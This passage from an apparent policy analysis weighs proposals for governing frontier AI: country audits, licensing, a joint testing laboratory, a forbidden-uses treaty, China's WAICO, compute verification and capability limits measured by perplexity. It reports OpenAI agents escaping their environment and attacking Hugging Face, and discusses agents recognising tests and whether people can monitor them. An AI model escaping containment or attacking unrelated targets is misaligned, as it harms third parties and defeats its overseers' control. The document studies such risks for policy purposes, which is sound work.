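A lighter design, based on aviation, would have an international body audit governments instead of companies. Auditors would check whether a country has AI safety laws, a regulator with enough trained staff, and a record of enforcing the rules. If a country failed the audit, other countries could refuse to buy models from it or sell it chips.

The auditors could work from laws, inspection files and interviews, so they would need few company secrets. Each government would have to consent to being audited, but its trading partners could act on the result without anyone's permission, much as the United States can bar unsafe foreign airlines from its airspace.

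However, ICAO had about fifty years of agreed standards to audit against when compulsory audits began, and AI has almost none. An early AI audit could check little more than whether a country has rules on paper. The United States might well fail because its arrangement for testing models before release is voluntary. Few governments would respond by cutting their own businesses off from American models. Many poorer countries would fail for lack of staff.

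A smaller scheme could avoid some of these problems. Only countries that host frontier developers or very large data centres would need a certificate, and auditors could start with narrow questions, such as whether the regulator is allowed to see a developer's test results before release. The scheme would be cheaper than an inspection agency and probably quicker to set up, but it would mainly embarrass governments.

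### Licensing frontier models

Bengio made a stricter proposal on 23 September, speaking for himself rather than for the Panel. He told the Security Council that frontier AI should need a licence, as medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was "safe to train and safe to deploy", and carry liability insurance.

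His wording implies two decisions, one before training and one before release. The first is more unusual, because medicines regulators focus mainly on what reaches patients. But a licence to sell would have come too late to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Any country with a frontier developer could pass its own licensing law without waiting for a treaty. The regulator would need training plans, test results, access to the model and the power to refuse a licence. Opposition can collapse quickly, as it did with the American medicines law of 1938. A bill had been before Congress for years when a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people in the autumn of 1937, and the law passed the following June. So far the AI incidents have not had this effect in Washington. According to Tanner and colleagues, the executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

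Bengio's proposal is hard to apply because nobody knows how to prove an advanced agent safe. If testers run an agent *n* times and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it breaks out of its environment less than once in a million runs, they would need about three million clean runs. The test conditions would also have to match real use, and the agent must not recognise that it is being tested. A regulator would therefore have to either refuse every application or license agents without proof that they are safe.

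Bengio would presumably answer that companies should not build a product they cannot prove safe. Regulators approve medicines whose rare side effects appear only after sale, but they can withdraw a medicine, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Insurance helps less than it seems to, because insurers price a risk from past losses, which hardly exist here, and because many countries cap what a nuclear operator must pay after an accident and leave the state to cover the rest.

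Licensing could also entrench the largest firms, which can best afford lawyers and tests. Delangue, of Hugging Face, told the Council that open-source tools should spread capabilities more widely, according to Xinhua. Exempting models below a threshold, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, would protect most small developers, but not those close to catching up with the leaders.

### A joint laboratory

The same OpenAI proposal mentions a project that major governments would set up and many existing AI efforts would join. This is close to what people usually mean by a "CERN for AI". At CERN, 12 European countries jointly paid for machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and their scientists published the results.

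A joint laboratory that built frontier models would need the leading companies' staff, methods and computers, so both the companies and their governments would have to agree. It would also need a great deal of money, since the largest American companies' capital spending for 2026 is hundreds of times CERN's yearly budget. A shared frontier model would be a military asset, and each member would worry about what the others might copy, whereas CERN's members had no military secrets at stake.

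A laboratory that only tested models would be much more realistic and would cost far less to run. It could begin with open-weight models, which it could test without the developer's permission. A health ministry could ask it to test medical translation in Tigrinya. The Panel could request tests instead of waiting for somebody to publish relevant evidence.

This laboratory would study older models while the dangerous ones stayed inside companies. But many faults in released models have never been properly tested, especially in languages other than English. A coalition of willing governments could start the work without the United States or China. They would probably do better to expand an existing institute than to spend five years setting up a new organisation, as CERN's founders did.

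### A treaty on forbidden uses

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Council that governments start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. Those states would make the banned use a crime at home and require developers to guard against it.

The Biological Weapons Convention already bans its members from developing biological weapons by any means, including AI. A new treaty would add something only if it put duties on AI developers, such as testing whether their models can help make these weapons and blocking dangerous requests. Checking compliance would be hard, because the evidence would be in private conversations with a model or on computers that outsiders can't see. The Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons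 programme for years after joining.

A ban on uses also doesn't address loss of control. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so no list of forbidden purposes would have covered the attack. Some participants in the Geneva Dialogue wanted bans on mass surveillance or social scoring, but these would forbid things that governments themselves do.

The reply is that an easy agreement is still worth having. It would give every developer the same minimum duty, prosecutors a clearly defined crime to charge, and American and Chinese officials some practice at agreeing on AI. It would also be cheap, because it could begin without inspectors. These benefits are modest, and governments might sign the agreement and treat the larger problem as solved.

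### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, though its agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter.

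WAICO aims to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it an answer to the call of the global South. Neither official account mentions a power to inspect, license or penalise anyone, or a right to information from developers. WAICO therefore looks more like a forum and a channel for Chinese technology and training than a regulator. The signing gave it founding members and a seat, but a treaty organisation normally also needs ratifications, a budget and staff before it can do much. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported only the signing.

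Western governments have reason to distrust the organisation, because China proposed it, hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI. The other members are unlikely to use it to restrain Chinese developers, and no country that hosts American or European laboratories belongs to it. Its defenders can answer that the American-led groups are no more universal, and that most of its likely members had no seat anywhere else. Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

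WAICO may be less likely to split the world into two camps than some fear. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO three weeks after joining the American-led Pax Silica. Other middle-sized countries will probably join both if they can.

### What could an inspector check?

An inspection agency would depend on verification, and so would any licence or limit that rival countries were meant to trust. Chips are the easiest place to start because a handful of companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. An agency could register each chip at the factory and ask its owner to account for it later. But companies have already sold millions of unregistered chips, and smugglers can move them.

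Large data centres are hard to hide because of the electricity they use. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly

*C* = *n* × *f* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *f* is the most calculations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. Suppose 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, work at 40% of that speed for 100 days. They perform about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A satellite or a grid operator would notice.

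A smaller training run is easier to hide. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. About 2,900 of the same chips could do that in 100 days on four megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building might use. As training methods improve, models need fewer calculations to reach the same ability, so the runs that produce it become easier to hide.

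A complete count of chips and power shows only the most a site could have done. To know what it did, inspectors would have to look inside the computers. One idea is for the developer to save snapshots of the model during training, so that inspectors could rerun short stretches and compare the results. Nobody has shown that this works at the scale of a frontier model, with a developer who wants to cheat, and without exposing trade secrets. A trained model is also harder to guard than uranium, because a thief can copy it onto a few disks without removing anything.

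Changes in how companies improve their models add to the difficulty. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that models improve through ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Later stages of training also consist largely of a model attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers from outside a data centre.

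Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, who would check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He pointed out that bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic has committed to the idea and begun working with such evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things they could track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

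METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much this kind of access can reveal. Anthropic said it made redactions to keep confidential methods from helping other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them, a sensible rule that an international agency could copy. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure which was right. An international inspector could therefore be unable to tell whether a developer had crossed a limit, even with access to every document.

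Embedded evaluators also can work only where a company or its government lets them in. American evaluators would not reassure the Chinese government about an American laboratory, and no Chinese developer has made a comparable offer to outsiders from the United States. A shared team might satisfy both governments, but each would have to let the other's experts into its most valuable laboratories.

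### Slowing AI down instead

A different remedy is to slow the technology until safeguards and institutions catch up. If the doubling time of AI time horizons rose from 3.6 months to 7.2, the horizons would grow about 3.2-fold between the Panel's yearly reports instead of tenfold. Publishing twice as often would bring the same improvement, but would mean more work for the Panel.

Amodei, who works in the industry, wrote in his September essay that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and that the OpenAI incident had shown a group of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He wanted companies in democratic countries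 to agree on standards and limits first, and the governments of those countries to seek agreement with authoritarian governments afterwards.

Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agreed about the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but objected to the person proposing to referee it, pointing out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly met Karpf's objection by calling for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

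Altman and Brockman made OpenAI's proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could raise them as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

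The two men argued that companies must share the same rules, because otherwise a cautious company falls behind. OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" in September, after an agent escaped. The two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

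### How would anyone measure the limit?

OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each word (or part of a word) in a passage, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of one in three has a perplexity of 3. Lower is better, so a limit on ability would set the lowest perplexity a model is allowed to have.

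OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures a week earlier, even though they gave competitors a clearer view of its position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered perplexity a good candidate for such a measure. He quotes a METR employee who was unsure it was the right one but thought it much better than counting computing power, because so much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently.

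Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

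The measure misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers take it before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model to solve science problems or write code. Developers could also easily game it, for instance by stopping pretraining just short of the limit or reporting results on passages that their model predicts poorly. And a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict.

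The last drawback is the most serious, because the Panel traced the OpenAI agents' misaligned goals to the rewards they received in training. A limit that drove companies towards more of that training could worsen the problem it was meant to contain. These drawbacks are not an argument against pacing, which Kaplan supports, but they mean that a usable limit would have to combine several measures, and an outsider would need to check each one.

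### The case against slowing down

If AI is as useful as its developers expect, people will die because of delays. Amodei wants a slower pace, but he wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Across every illness AI might help to treat, a year's delay would do great harm, and that harm is far more predictable than a catastrophe whose probability the Panel could not estimate.

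The companies most likely to obey a limit are also the careful ones. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so a pause by the leaders would shorten the lead of the developers with the best safeguards without much delaying the dangerous abilities. It would also hurt defenders, because the models that can break into a hospital's computers can also find the flaws before attackers do, and a hospital is better off if its defenders have the stronger model. Amodei uses a version of this argument to reject a complete stop, which he thinks would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

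A limit set by today's market leaders could protect their position for years. Competition authorities usually treat an agreement among market leaders to hold back their products as a cartel, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman themselves wrote that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. To enforce a limit worldwide, governments might need something like the global surveillance that OpenAI warned of in 2023. OpenAI argued then that even this might fail to stop superintelligence.

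Finally, the OpenAI incident can support a much less drastic conclusion. Basic security was poor, so companies should fix it. Slowing every laboratory is a poor way to address a security failure at one of them.

Bengio disputes that competition prevents companies from slowing down. He told the Council that companies say they would if they could, and "they can", but that nobody should count on them to do it. OpenAI's pause in September supports his claim that they can, at least for short periods.

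The arguments against slowing down are strongest against a long halt or a halt by a single country. They are weaker against OpenAI's actual condition, that developers show they can monitor a model before they build a stronger one, because a model that nobody can monitor is also a poor choice to run a hospital's defences. But someone other than the developers has to judge whether they have met the condition, which raises the verification problem again.

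### What each proposal would fix

UN assessments can fail because the findings are out of date, the Panel cannot get the evidence, or governments decide nothing. Most of the proposed bodies would do little to keep the findings current.

| Proposal | Stale findings | Missing evidence | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Little effect | Strong, if inspectors may share findings with the Panel | Enforces limits, but a treaty must set them first |
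| Certification of countries' rules | Little effect | Slight: shows which regulators can see test results | Gives trading partners a reason to act |
| Licensing | Little effect | Strong: developers must produce evidence to get a licence | Strong: a regulator must approve or refuse each model |
| Joint testing laboratory | Some: new results between reports | Strong for open-weight models, weak for restricted ones | None |
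| Treaty on forbidden uses | None | None | Settles only the uses on its list |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None | None so far | Could help its members agree, without announced powers to enforce |
| Pacing | Strong: findings stay current for longer | Some, through embedded evaluators | Gives governments more time, which they may not use |
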